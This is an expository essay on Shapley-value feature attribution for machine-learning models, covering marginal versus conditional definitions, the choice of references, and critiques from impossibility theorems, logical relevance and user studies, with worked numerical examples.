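In 2020, Hugh Chen, Joseph Janizek, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on what the explanation is for. They recommend marginal values, which give no credit to features the model ignores, for explaining how a particular model behaves. For learning about the process behind the data, they recommend conditional values, which share credit among features that carry the same information. Papers still describe the choice in these terms, including *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* in 2026.

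Chen and colleagues tested the idea on linear models, for which they had found a faster way to compute conditional values. If the features are jointly normal with means $\mu$, their formula simplifies to

$$\phi_i = \beta\, T_i\,(x - \mu),$$

where $\beta$ contains the model's coefficients and the matrix $T_i$ depends only on the covariances of the features. Computing $T_i$ takes exponential time, but one only has to do it once, and each explanation then needs just a few multiplications. For the earlier model that returns $x_1$, with a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives $x_1 - 0.4x_2$ to the first feature and $0.4x_2$ to the second.

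### The two case studies

The first case study concerns loan applicants who want to know what to change. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict whether a borrower would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features once by marginal Shapley values and once by conditional ones. They then replaced up to ten of the applicant's values with the average, one at a time in each ranking's order, and measured the change in the predicted log-odds of default. The log-odds fell much further with the marginal ranking.

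This result follows from the measure, because replacing feature $i$ with its average in a linear model changes the output by $-\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is the marginal Shapley value with its sign reversed. Replacing features in descending order of marginal value therefore lowers the log-odds at least as fast as any other order. Ranking by conditional values can waste a step on a feature the model ignores. Suppose the model is $x_1 + 0.3x_3$, where $x_3$ is independent of the other features and has a mean of 0. At (1, 1, 1) the marginal values are 1, 0 and 0.3, and the conditional values are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. An applicant who follows the conditional ranking changes $x_2$ second, which has no effect on the score.

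For the second case study, Chen, Janizek and colleagues used measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. A researcher with such data may want to know which genes affect the response to a drug. So that they would know the right answer, they simulated the response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They trained a Lasso model, ranked the genes by their average absolute Shapley value under each definition, and counted how many of the 40 appeared at the top of each list. Both rankings were better than a random order, and the conditional one found more of the 40 genes at every position.

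Conditional values do better here because Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. A dropped gene has a marginal value of zero even if it affects the response, but its conditional value is positive if it is correlated with a gene that Lasso kept. The same is true of a correlated gene with no effect on the response, so conditional values can identify a group of genes without showing which of them affect the response.

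Chen, Janizek and colleagues also tried changing the model instead of the definition. They replaced Lasso with Elastic Net, a form of regression that tends to spread its coefficients over correlated features. Using marginal values, they identified more of the 40 genes with Elastic Net than with Lasso, and did about as well as with conditional values for Lasso. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. Researchers may therefore not need conditional values for this task.

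### Questions about both the model and the world

Choosing the definition by purpose requires people to know which kind of question they are asking. That is harder than the case studies suggest, and even experts disagree. Watson considers causal values necessary for both discovery and planning, which would include the gene study and the loan applicant. A laboratory that switches off a gene and an applicant who takes a better-paid job are both intervening in the world.

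Marginal values can understate what such an applicant would gain. Suppose the bank's score is income plus twice savings, and every additional 10 of income leads her to save another 5. Earning 10 more then raises her score by 20, but the marginal calculation holds savings fixed and counts only 10. The LendingClub test has the same limitation, because it changes each feature without changing the others.

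A regulator who asks whether a credit model relies on a proxy for a protected trait also needs to know about both the model and the data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues suggest using conditional values for such cases. Their example is a linear model trained on health data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. It uses age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. When they included body mass index as a fifth player, it received credit under conditional values, and the other features became relatively less important. They point out that an ordinary analysis of correlations could also find such a connection.

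Conditional values alone cannot show whether a model uses the trait directly, so the regulator also needs the marginal values. Even together, the two cannot show that a feature correlated with the trait is an improper proxy. Income, for example, might be correlated with the trait but predict repayment equally well within each group. Checking this requires data on who repaid their loans, which neither calculation uses. If the concern is that one group gets fewer loans, comparing approval rates is more direct than computing either kind of Shapley value.

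Chen, Janizek and colleagues hope that future work can avoid the choice by rewriting models in terms of independent underlying factors, for which the two definitions agree. But there may be several ways to do this. For the model that returns $x_1$, writing $x_1 = 0.8x_2 + u$, as in the example for Shapley Flow, gives 0.8 to $x_2$ and 0.2 to $u$. Writing $x_2 = 0.8x_1 + e$ instead, with $e$ independent of $x_1$, gives 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $e$. Both versions fit the data equally well, so the user needs causal knowledge here too.

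### Turning a comparison into a procedure

Even someone who has settled on marginal values must choose the reference inputs. Merrick and Taly, who treat every attribution as a comparison with references, turn this choice into a procedure they call "formulate, approximate, explain":

1. Formulate a question that names a comparison, such as why this applicant's predicted risk is higher than that of accepted applicants. This determines the group of references.
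2. Draw references from the group and compute baseline Shapley values for each one.
3. Summarise the results, after checking whether an average would hide important differences.

Because the average attribution $\bar\phi_i$ is an ordinary sample mean, a 95% confidence interval is easy to compute. With $N$ references and a standard deviation of $s_i$ between their attributions, it is

$$\bar\phi_i \pm \frac{1.96\, s_i}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

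If there are too many features to compute exact values, one can draw new random orders of the features for each reference. The standard deviation then includes the errors from both the references and the orders, and the same formula applies. This requires an unbiased estimate for each reference, which permutation sampling provides. Merrick and Taly caution that nobody had proved that KernelSHAP's estimates are unbiased.

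Merrick and Taly illustrate the intervals with a prediction of 210 bicycle rentals for 9 p.m. on a day in May. With 100 references, the hour had an attribution of −10 and an interval from −36 to 15, so even its sign was uncertain. The KernelSHAP software then warned users who supplied more than 100 references. With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1, about ten times narrower. Narrowing an interval that much takes about a hundred times as many references. For the working-day feature, they report an estimate of 8 from the 100 references, with an interval from −1 to 12. One of these numbers must be wrong, because the interval should be centred on the estimate.

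A narrow interval shows only that the average is precise. To see what the average hides, Merrick and Taly used a clustering algorithm to sort the references into five groups with similar attributions:

| References | Share | Average prediction | Hour | Temperature | Working day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 12.9% | 309 | −86 | 14 | −28 |
| Group 2 | 27.6% | 28 | 140 | 32 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 10.5% | 375 | −247 | 58 | 16 |
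| Group 4 | 32.5% | 131 | 31 | 38 | 3 |
| Group 5 | 16.5% | 128 | −57 | 107 | 13 |
| All | 100% | 151 | 3 | 47 | 1 |

The hour adds 140 rentals relative to the second group, which has very low predictions, and subtracts 247 relative to the third, which has high ones. These effects almost cancel in the average of 3. Merrick and Taly chose the number of groups arbitrarily, and a user still has to find out what the references in each group have in common. The method is therefore better for exploring a prediction than for giving a final explanation.

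### Which references to use

Unsuitable references can dominate an explanation. Merrick and Taly explained why a model predicted a low income for a well-educated person in the census data. With references drawn uniformly from the range of each feature, capital gains had an attribution of −0.79 and no other feature exceeded 0.04 in absolute value. The person had no capital gains, like more than 90% of people in the data. Uniform draws almost never produce a zero, so the calculation compared this person almost entirely with people who had capital gains. With references drawn from the data, the attribution to capital gains was −0.03.

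According to *RelShap*, the choice between the training data and the full data set matters little if both have the same distribution. The paper also cites Laberge and colleagues (2022), who showed that heavily skewed or deliberately manipulated references can distort SHAP explanations substantially. For example, a lender could hide its use of income by choosing only references with the same income as the applicant. An auditor should therefore choose the references independently of the company under audit.

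To save time, some users replace the background data with a few cluster centres. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that this changes the quantity being estimated. A random sample of records estimates the attributions for the whole data set, and its error shrinks as the sample grows. Cluster centres define a different background distribution, so sampling more coalitions cannot remove the difference. With a single cluster, the centre is the average applicant, and using that baseline can change the attributions of a non-linear model, as the section on SHAP showed.

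### Fitting the references to the person asking

Watson would let the person who wants the explanation choose the references by naming the outcome to compare with, the features to hold fixed, and how the remaining features may vary. In the bank example, an applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 40 might want to be compared only with people who earn the same. Two of the four past applicants do, with savings of 10 and 40. The attribution for income then falls from 10 to 0, and the attribution for savings falls from 50 to 30.

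Watson also uses decision theory to choose among possible reference groups. Each group produces attributions $\phi$, which change the person's beliefs $p$ about some hypotheses $h$. If $u(a,h)$ is the benefit of action $a$ when $h$ is true, the reward from an explanation is

$$r = \max_a \sum_h p(h \mid \phi)\, u(a,h).$$

The "rational" Shapley values are those with the highest expected reward. Watson proves that, if a suitable group of references exists, they are the only attributions that maximize expected reward and satisfy Shapley's axioms.

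One of Watson's examples uses COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its model is secret, so he trained a random forest to imitate its scores for violent offences. He then considered a 21-year-old Black defendant with one prior offence and a very high score, who is deciding whether to sue. The reference group was 356 people aged 33 or under with at least one prior offence and a predicted risk in the lower half. This group is a sensible choice for explaining why the defendant's score is so much higher than those of other young people with a record. The gap between the race attributions of Black and white defendants was larger with this reference group than with the whole data set.

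The decision rule is less convincing. Suing is worth 5 to the defendant if the software is biased and −1 if it is not, while not suing is worth 0. At even odds, suing has an expected value of 2. An explanation that raised the probability of bias to 70% would increase this to 3.2. Watson prefers the restricted comparison because it strengthens the belief in bias and so raises the expected value. But the defendant would sue at any probability of bias above 1/6, and the explanation does not change whether the software is biased. This way of choosing favours whichever comparison makes the case look strongest. Avoiding that would require choosing the comparison before seeing its result.

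In another example, two patients, Bert and Ernie, have identical medical data, but Bert would rather eat less fat and Ernie would rather eat fewer carbohydrates. Using different references for the two men gives body mass index an attribution of 94.9 for Bert and 42.6 for Ernie, and blood pressure 29.2 for Bert and 66.9 for Ernie. Watson considers this useful because a low-fat diet is slightly better for losing weight and a low-carbohydrate diet also reduces blood pressure. But in Watson's numbers, each man prefers his own diet whether or not his risk falls. An explanation could change either man's choice only by showing that the other diet is much more likely to work.

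An explanation tool could apply Watson's practical idea without the decision theory, by asking users what outcome they expected and which features they cannot change.

### What the software computes

Many users accept whichever definition their software uses without choosing one. The most widely used open-source packages compute marginal values, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), and *FairSHAP* (2025) describes the shap library the same way. The shapr package estimates conditional values, so two people can get different attributions for the same prediction just because they installed different packages.

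Defaults can also change between versions of a package, as they did for TreeSHAP, so anyone who publishes SHAP values should name the package and its version.

### A checklist for reporting

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the 2026 survey by Rebecca Afriyie Sarpong and Daniel Commey, proposes a ten-item checklist for published attributions. Three items define the problem: the model and output to explain, what counts as a feature, and the reference inputs. Four describe the method: the value function, the sampling strategy, the axioms it satisfies, and the approximation error. For the other three, researchers should check that the attributions change when they randomise the model's parameters or training labels, measure how faithful and stable the attributions are, and state which known problems may apply.

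The survey correctly describes which definition Janzing and colleagues and Aas and colleagues each favour, but several of its other summaries do not match the original papers:

| Original work | Description in the survey | The work itself |
|---|---|---|
| Lundberg and Lee | Local accuracy, missingness and consistency determine the Shapley value | The theorem also needs symmetry |
| Covert and Lee | Unbiased KernelSHAP corrects a bias caused by paired sampling | Pairing reduces variance, and the unbiased version uses an exact matrix instead of an estimated one |
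| Janzing and colleagues | A causal interpretation requires the user to specify the causal graph correctly | The argument does not require knowing how the real features affect each other |
| Frye and colleagues, on the data manifold | Marginal values computed only with realistic inputs | Conditional values |

The survey's table of axioms has similar problems. It lists exact Shapley values as always giving zero to features the model does not use, which is false for the conditional definition. It also lists TreeSHAP as giving the same attributions to any two models that compute the same function. Filom and colleagues' pair of trees shows that this can fail when the algorithm uses training counts.

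The checklist is still useful despite these errors, and it would resolve much of the confusion over definitions if researchers followed it. But a report can easily leave something out, as Sarpong and Commey's own example does. They describe a TreeSHAP analysis of a credit model with 1,000 reference records drawn from the training data, and state that it has no sampling error, although another 1,000 records would give somewhat different attributions.

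The checklist also has no item for the question that the attributions are meant to answer. Without knowing that question, a reader can reproduce the numbers but cannot judge whether the researchers chose a suitable definition and references. One sentence would be enough to state it, such as "We want to know why the model gave this applicant a higher risk than the applicants it accepted."

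## From 2020: whether Shapley values answer the questions people ask

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) doubt that choosing a definition to suit the question will produce a Shapley value that answers it. They argue that every value function has a mathematical drawback, that additive shares misrepresent models in which features interact, and that people cannot tell from the numbers what to change. They advise against Shapley values except in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation.

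### Copies and engineered features

Under the conditional definition, attributions depend on which features count as players. Sundararajan and Najmi showed this with a feature the model does not use, and Kumar and colleagues showed it with an exact copy of a feature.

Suppose the expected output rises by 12 when features A and B are both known, but not at all when only one of them is. Each gets 6. Now add feature C, a copy of B. Knowing C is as good as knowing B, so A's attribution becomes

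$$\phi_A = \tfrac13\left[v(A) - v(\emptyset)\right] + \tfrac23\left[v(AB) - v(B)\right] = 8.$$

A's share grows because A now follows B or its copy, C, in two thirds of the orders instead of half. B and C get 2 each. If B is a sensitive feature and C is a harmless-looking one that always matches it, B gets 2 in an audit that includes C and 6 in one that leaves C out, even though the model's predictions are the same in both.

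Kumar and colleagues consider asymmetric Shapley values as a remedy. If B causes C, then C gets nothing, and they say that A and B keep the attributions they would have had without the copy. Their claim about A and B is false if all permitted orders have equal weight. B comes before C in three orders, and A follows B in two of them, so A still gets 8 and B gets 4. A simpler remedy is to treat B and C as a single player, which restores the original 6 and 6. Adding the separate attributions of B and C, as Aas and colleagues did with groups of correlated features, gives the pair only 4.

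The marginal definition has the familiar problem of unrealistic inputs. Kumar and colleagues point out that engineered features, which are calculated from other features, make such inputs almost unavoidable. If $x_3 = x_1x_2$, drawing $x_3$ separately nearly always breaks the equation, so the model must predict for a case that cannot exist. They also cite an attack by Slack and colleagues (2020), who built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP generates. KernelSHAP's explanations made these models look fair.

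### Equal shares for unequal features

Kumar and colleagues accept that Shapley values make sense for additive models. Their objection concerns models such as the product

$$f(x) = x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n,$$

with independent features that average zero. If even one feature is unknown, the expected output is zero. Whichever feature comes last therefore gets all the credit, and every feature has an attribution of $f(x)/n$, whatever its value.

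For the input (1, 10), for example, both features get 5. But raising the first by 1 doubles the output to 20, while raising the second by 1 increases it only to 11. The attributions are therefore a misleading guide to the effect of changing a feature, though they correctly reflect that both features were equally necessary for a nonzero output.

Kumar and colleagues blame the additivity axiom. Without it, one could give zero to every dummy feature and divide the total equally among the others. In the bank example, income and savings would get 30 each instead of 10 and 50. They agree that this rule is useless for a linear model, but argue that the Shapley value is just as uninformative for a product. The comparison leaves out Young's result, which does not require additivity. Even people who do not care about additivity have a reason to reject equal division, because it violates strong monotonicity.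 One feature's share rises when another feature becomes more influential.

Another of their arguments comes from research on how people explain events. Suppose a beetle grows long wings only at a certain temperature and only if it has at least one of two mutations. If a long-winged beetle has both mutations, the temperature was necessary but neither mutation was, and people tend to prefer the necessary cause. Kumar and colleagues consider this at odds with dividing the prediction among the three causes. But with the absence of all three as the baseline, the Shapley value gives 2/3 to temperature and 1/6 to each mutation, a ranking that agrees with people's preference. When the causes are added one at a time in every possible order, the temperature completes the conditions unless it comes first, whereas a mutation does so only when it comes second, right after the temperature. The values don't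 show the rule, so a reader who sees 2/3 cannot tell that the temperature was necessary.

### Measuring what the shares leave out

Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021) developed a measure of this loss in *Shapley Residuals*. It distinguishes, for example, a game in which two features each add 6, whether or not the other is present, from one in which they add 12 together and nothing separately. Each feature has a Shapley value of 6 in both games, although neither ever contributes 6 in the second.

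The method treats the coalitions as the corners of a cube (a square for two features). Each edge joins two coalitions that differ by one feature, and the number on it is that feature's marginal contribution. To find the residual of feature $i$:

1. Keep the numbers on the edges where $i$ joins, and set all others to zero.
2. Find the game whose own marginal contributions come closest to these numbers, measured by the sum of squared differences. This is an orthogonal projection, and the full coalition's value in the new game is $i$'s Shapley value.
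3. Subtract the new game's marginal contributions from the numbers in step 1. What remains is the residual.

In the second game, feature 1 contributes 0 when it joins first and 12 when it joins feature 2. The closest game assigns a value of 3 to feature 1 alone, −3 to feature 2 alone and 6 to both together. The contributions in this closest game differ from the target by 3 on each of the four edges. In the first game, the residual is zero because feature 1 always contributes the same amount.

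Kumar and colleagues use residuals to warn practitioners not to overestimate how much Shapley values tell them about a model. A large residual shows that a feature's effect depends on other features, but its size alone does not show which ones. The SHAP interaction values introduced with TreeSHAP can help because they assign joint effects to particular pairs of features.

### Choosing which features to keep

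People also use Shapley values to choose the features for a model. In the usual game, $v(S)$ is the predictive performance achieved with the features in $S$, and the user keeps the features with the highest Shapley values. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021) argue in *Shapley Values for Feature Selection* that the axioms do not justify this method of selection and can even work against it.

In one of their examples, three passengers share a taxi and have Shapley values of 1, 3 and 6. Fares of 3, 7 and 10 to three stops along the same road produce these values. All three passengers split the first 3, the two who stay on split the next 4, and the last one pays the final 3. If the passengers are features and the fare is predictive performance, a set of features performs as well as its best member. The third feature achieves the full 10 alone, and adding the other two doesn't improve on it. They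 still get 4 of the 10 between them, because the Shapley value averages over every order in which the features can be added, including those where one or both come before the third.

In a second game, features 1, 2 and 3 have Shapley values of 2, 4 and 4, and ranking them by value can lead to the wrong choice. These values arise, for instance, if features 2 and 3 are copies that give a performance of 7, separately or together, and feature 1 gives 0 alone but raises the performance of either copy to 10. Keeping the two features with the highest values means keeping both copies, for a performance of 7. Replacing either copy with feature 1, which has the lowest value, would give 10.

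Efficiency and symmetry are reasonable requirements for dividing a payoff, but feature selection depends on how well the chosen set performs, and Shapley values average over many sets that nobody intends to use. *Feature Importance* (2023) asks why a measure of importance should refer to every submodel, or be additive when features interact. It adds that a Shapley value of 7.2 has no clear meaning. The number does have the same unit as $v$ and is defined as an average contribution, but it usually does not correspond to the effect of adding or removing the feature in any particular model. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) warns that irrelevant variables can receive non-zero values, which undermines the use of Shapley values for both scientific discovery and selection.

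Still, Shapley values can work in practice for selecting features. Fryer and colleagues used simulated data to test whether they could identify the Markov boundary, the smallest set of features that makes all the others redundant for predicting the outcome. SAGE, which divides a model's predictive performance over a whole data set among its features, did well in two of three experiments. It would be sensible to use Shapley values to shorten a long list of candidates, then compare the remaining sets of features directly on data the models have not seen.

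Correlated features also make it hard to produce a ranking that holds for more than one model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, argues that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose two models predict equally well, but one relies more on feature 1 and the other more on feature 2. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them, so it is not stable. A ranking that stays the same is unfaithful to at least one model, unless it ties the two features, in which case it is not complete. The preprint gives a four-line proof, checked with Lean, software for verifying mathematical proofs.

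This is another form of the earlier dispute over copied features. For a single model the impossibility does not arise.

### What happens if a feature changes

A person with a low score usually wants to know how to raise it. Kumar and colleagues use a model with one feature to show why an attribution may not help:

$$f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2,$$

where $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0. Someone with $x = 1$ gets an output of 2, so the attribution is 2. Because $x$ is above average and its attribution is positive, this person may think that raising it further would help. In fact the output is already at its maximum, and any change would lower it.

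Choosing a better reference does not solve the problem. The classifier from the section on QII approves only people who are old and have a high income. If we compare a young person on a low income with someone it approved, age and income each get −1/2, but changing either one alone would still leave her rejected. The attribution averages the effect of changing a feature over different coalitions, while she can make the change only starting from her current age and income.

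In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a general result of this kind for methods that are complete (another word for efficient) and linear. When a model is a sum of one-feature terms, a linear method handles each term separately. Marginal Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.

The task is to infer from an attribution how the model behaves near the explained input. For example, a user might have to decide whether a small increase in savings raises or lowers the score. Let the sensitivity of her decision rule be the probability that it correctly answers "raises", in the worst case over all models where that is true. Let its specificity be the same probability for "lowers". The theorem states that for any rule based on the attributions,

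$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

Someone who ignores the attributions and answers "raises" with probability $p$ is right with probability $p$ about the first kind of model and $1-p$ about the second, so the sum is always 1. By this measure, the method can fail to improve on random guessing.

The theorem assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour near the explained input does not determine its behaviour farther away. Neural networks easily satisfy this. The theorem also assumes that some reference inputs lie outside the neighbourhood the question is about, as they usually do.

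The bank's applicant with savings of 40 shows why the theorem holds. The four past applicants have savings of 0, 10, 10 and 40. Suppose the bank adds one of two functions of savings to the applicant's income, with straight lines between the points:

| Savings | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 60 | 100 |
| 40 | 80 | 80 |
| 45 | 90 | 70 |

Both functions give savings an attribution of 80 − 30 = 50, because they agree at every value in the background data. Saving a little more raises the score under the first function and lowers it under the second. A rule that uses only the attributions must answer "raises" with the same probability $p$ in both cases, so it is right with probability $p$ in the first case and $1-p$ in the second.

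The result does not rule out several uses of Shapley values. A user who knows that the model is linear can recover the exact coefficient by dividing the attribution by the feature's distance from its average. The bound also describes the worst case over a class of models, so attributions may well be informative about many of the models that people train. But Bilodeau and colleagues also derive a result in which the attribution's sign is wrong at least a quarter of the time, so the failures are not limited to rare exceptions. They prove their results for marginal SHAP and leave conditional values to future work. The two are equal when the features are independent, so switching to the conditional definition does not avoid the problem in general.

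The theorem also does not show that the attributions divide the total incorrectly. Under either function, the applicant's savings account for 50 of the 60 points between her score and the average. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable. That is a different claim, because Shapley values satisfy both requirements and the theorem concerns what a user can infer from them.

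Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then testing the model on it directly. For the applicant, this means running the model with savings of 41, 42 and so on. A few such runs distinguish the two functions, which a more accurate estimate of the Shapley value would never do.

### Features that logic calls irrelevant

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva criticise Shapley values on logical grounds in a series of papers that includes *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They start from abductive explanations. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Dropping any feature from the set would lose the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise.

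Shapley values do not always reflect this distinction. In the OR example, the input (1, 0) has an output of 1, which the first feature alone guarantees. The second feature is therefore irrelevant, but its attribution is −1/8. Huang and Marques-Silva also show that a relevant feature can have an attribution of zero, that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one, and that both can happen with the same pair of features. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with arbitrarily many variables.

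A small example, not one of theirs, shows how this can happen. A bank approves every application without a fraud flag. It approves a flagged application only if the applicant passes three checks. All 16 combinations are equally likely:

| Flag | Checks | Decision | Number of combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any results | 1 (approve) | 8 |
| Yes | All three passed | 1 (approve) | 1 |
| Yes | At least one failed | 0 (reject) | 7 |

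Consider a flagged applicant who passes all three checks. The checks guarantee approval with or without the flag, so they form the only abductive explanation and the flag is irrelevant. The average output is 9/16. To find the flag's attribution, compare the expected output before and after the flag becomes known, for each number of checks already known:

| Checks known | Flag unknown | Flag known | Change |
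|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9/16 | 1/8 | −7/16 |
| 1 | 5/8 | 1/4 | −3/8 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The flag is equally likely to be added in each of the four positions, so its attribution is the average change, −17/64. The attributions must add up to 1 − 9/16 = 28/64, which leaves 15/64 for each of the three checks. The irrelevant flag therefore ranks above all three relevant checks by absolute size.

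Whether this is a mistake depends on the question. If the applicant asks what was enough to secure the approval, the answer should not include the flag. But a bank employee who learns of the flag before seeing the checks should lower her estimate of the chance of approval from 9/16 to 1/8. The negative attribution correctly reflects that the flag counted against the applicant, although the checks outweighed it.

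*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers the objection that attribution and logical relevance are different measures, and replies that it is hard to see what meaning Shapley values could have that would not mislead people. It also cites Štrumbelj and Kononenko's claim that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a value of zero. That claim would be false if "no influence" meant logical irrelevance. But in the axiom it means that the feature adds nothing to any coalition, and the flag adds something to at least one. The critique therefore refutes a common way of reading Shapley values, but not the axiom.

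*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes the mismatch to coalitions that should not count towards a feature's importance. One alternative, used in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023), is to combine only the abductive explanations, with other measures of voting power such as the Deegan–Packel index. This index gives each explanation equal weight and divides that weight equally among its features. In the example, each check gets 1/3 and the flag gets nothing. The paper rules out the Shapley value for this purpose because computing it also requires the worth of other coalitions.

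That obstacle is easy to overcome, since the abductive explanations already determine which coalitions guarantee the prediction. One can set

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the values in } S \text{ guarantee the prediction,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and apply Shapley's formula as usual. A logically irrelevant feature never turns a coalition without a guarantee into one with a guarantee, so it always gets zero. With this value function, each check again gets 1/3 and the flag gets 0.

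*Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* proposes a repair along these lines that redefines SHAP scores instead of changing the rule for dividing the payoff. It identifies families of classifiers for which the new scores can be computed tractably, and suggests changes to existing SHAP software that remove some of the known problems with negligible loss of speed.

A value function based on guarantees assigns no more value to a coalition that makes approval 99% likely than to one that reveals nothing. The scores also no longer divide the difference between the prediction and the average, so the applicant cannot learn from them that the flag reduced her chances. The scores suit someone who needs to know which facts were sufficient for a decision, such as a lawyer checking whether a stated reason could have justified it.

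### How people read the numbers

In the 2014 experiment, attributions helped 122 students predict the outputs of simple models. Later studies examined the harder task of judging a model or a prediction. Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197 to learn how they used interpretability tools, including the SHAP package. Kumar and colleagues report that many participants did not understand what a SHAP analysis represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

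One reason may be that people look for results they already expect. Passi and Jackson (2018) spent time with a company's data science team and described a meeting where managers approved a model because some of its most important features matched their intuitions. When other features did not match, a data scientist said that models use complicated mathematics and do not approach data as people do. With that attitude, no list of features can count against a model, because people take expected features as confirmation and unexpected ones as a sign that the model has found something people missed.

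Because of the same habit, people are tempted to choose whichever explanation looks most plausible, and different methods often explain the same prediction differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

Kumar and colleagues also cite two studies that measured how well people performed. Weerts and colleagues (2019) found no evidence that SHAP explanations helped users assess whether a prediction was correct. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) showed participants either a transparent model with few features or a less transparent one. Those with the transparent model were better at predicting its outputs, as the students had been with attributions. But they were no better at following the model when it was right,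 and worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information. This study did not test Shapley values, so it is only indirect evidence about them.

These results are compatible with the earlier experiment. Attributions add up to the model's output whether the output is right or wrong, so they contain no direct sign of an error. They can reveal an error only to someone who knows the subject well enough to recognise a bad reason for a prediction, such as a hospital model's reliance on the type of scanner instead of the patient's scan. The students' task required no such knowledge.

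Kumar and colleagues list four things that data scientists might want to know about a model: whether someone made an error in processing a feature, whether the model relies on accidental patterns in the training data, whether it has inappropriate biases, and whether adding or removing a feature would improve its accuracy. A surprising attribution can prompt an investigation into any of these, but answering the question requires other checks. To find out whether a feature improves accuracy, the data scientist can train the model with and without it and compare the two versions on new data.
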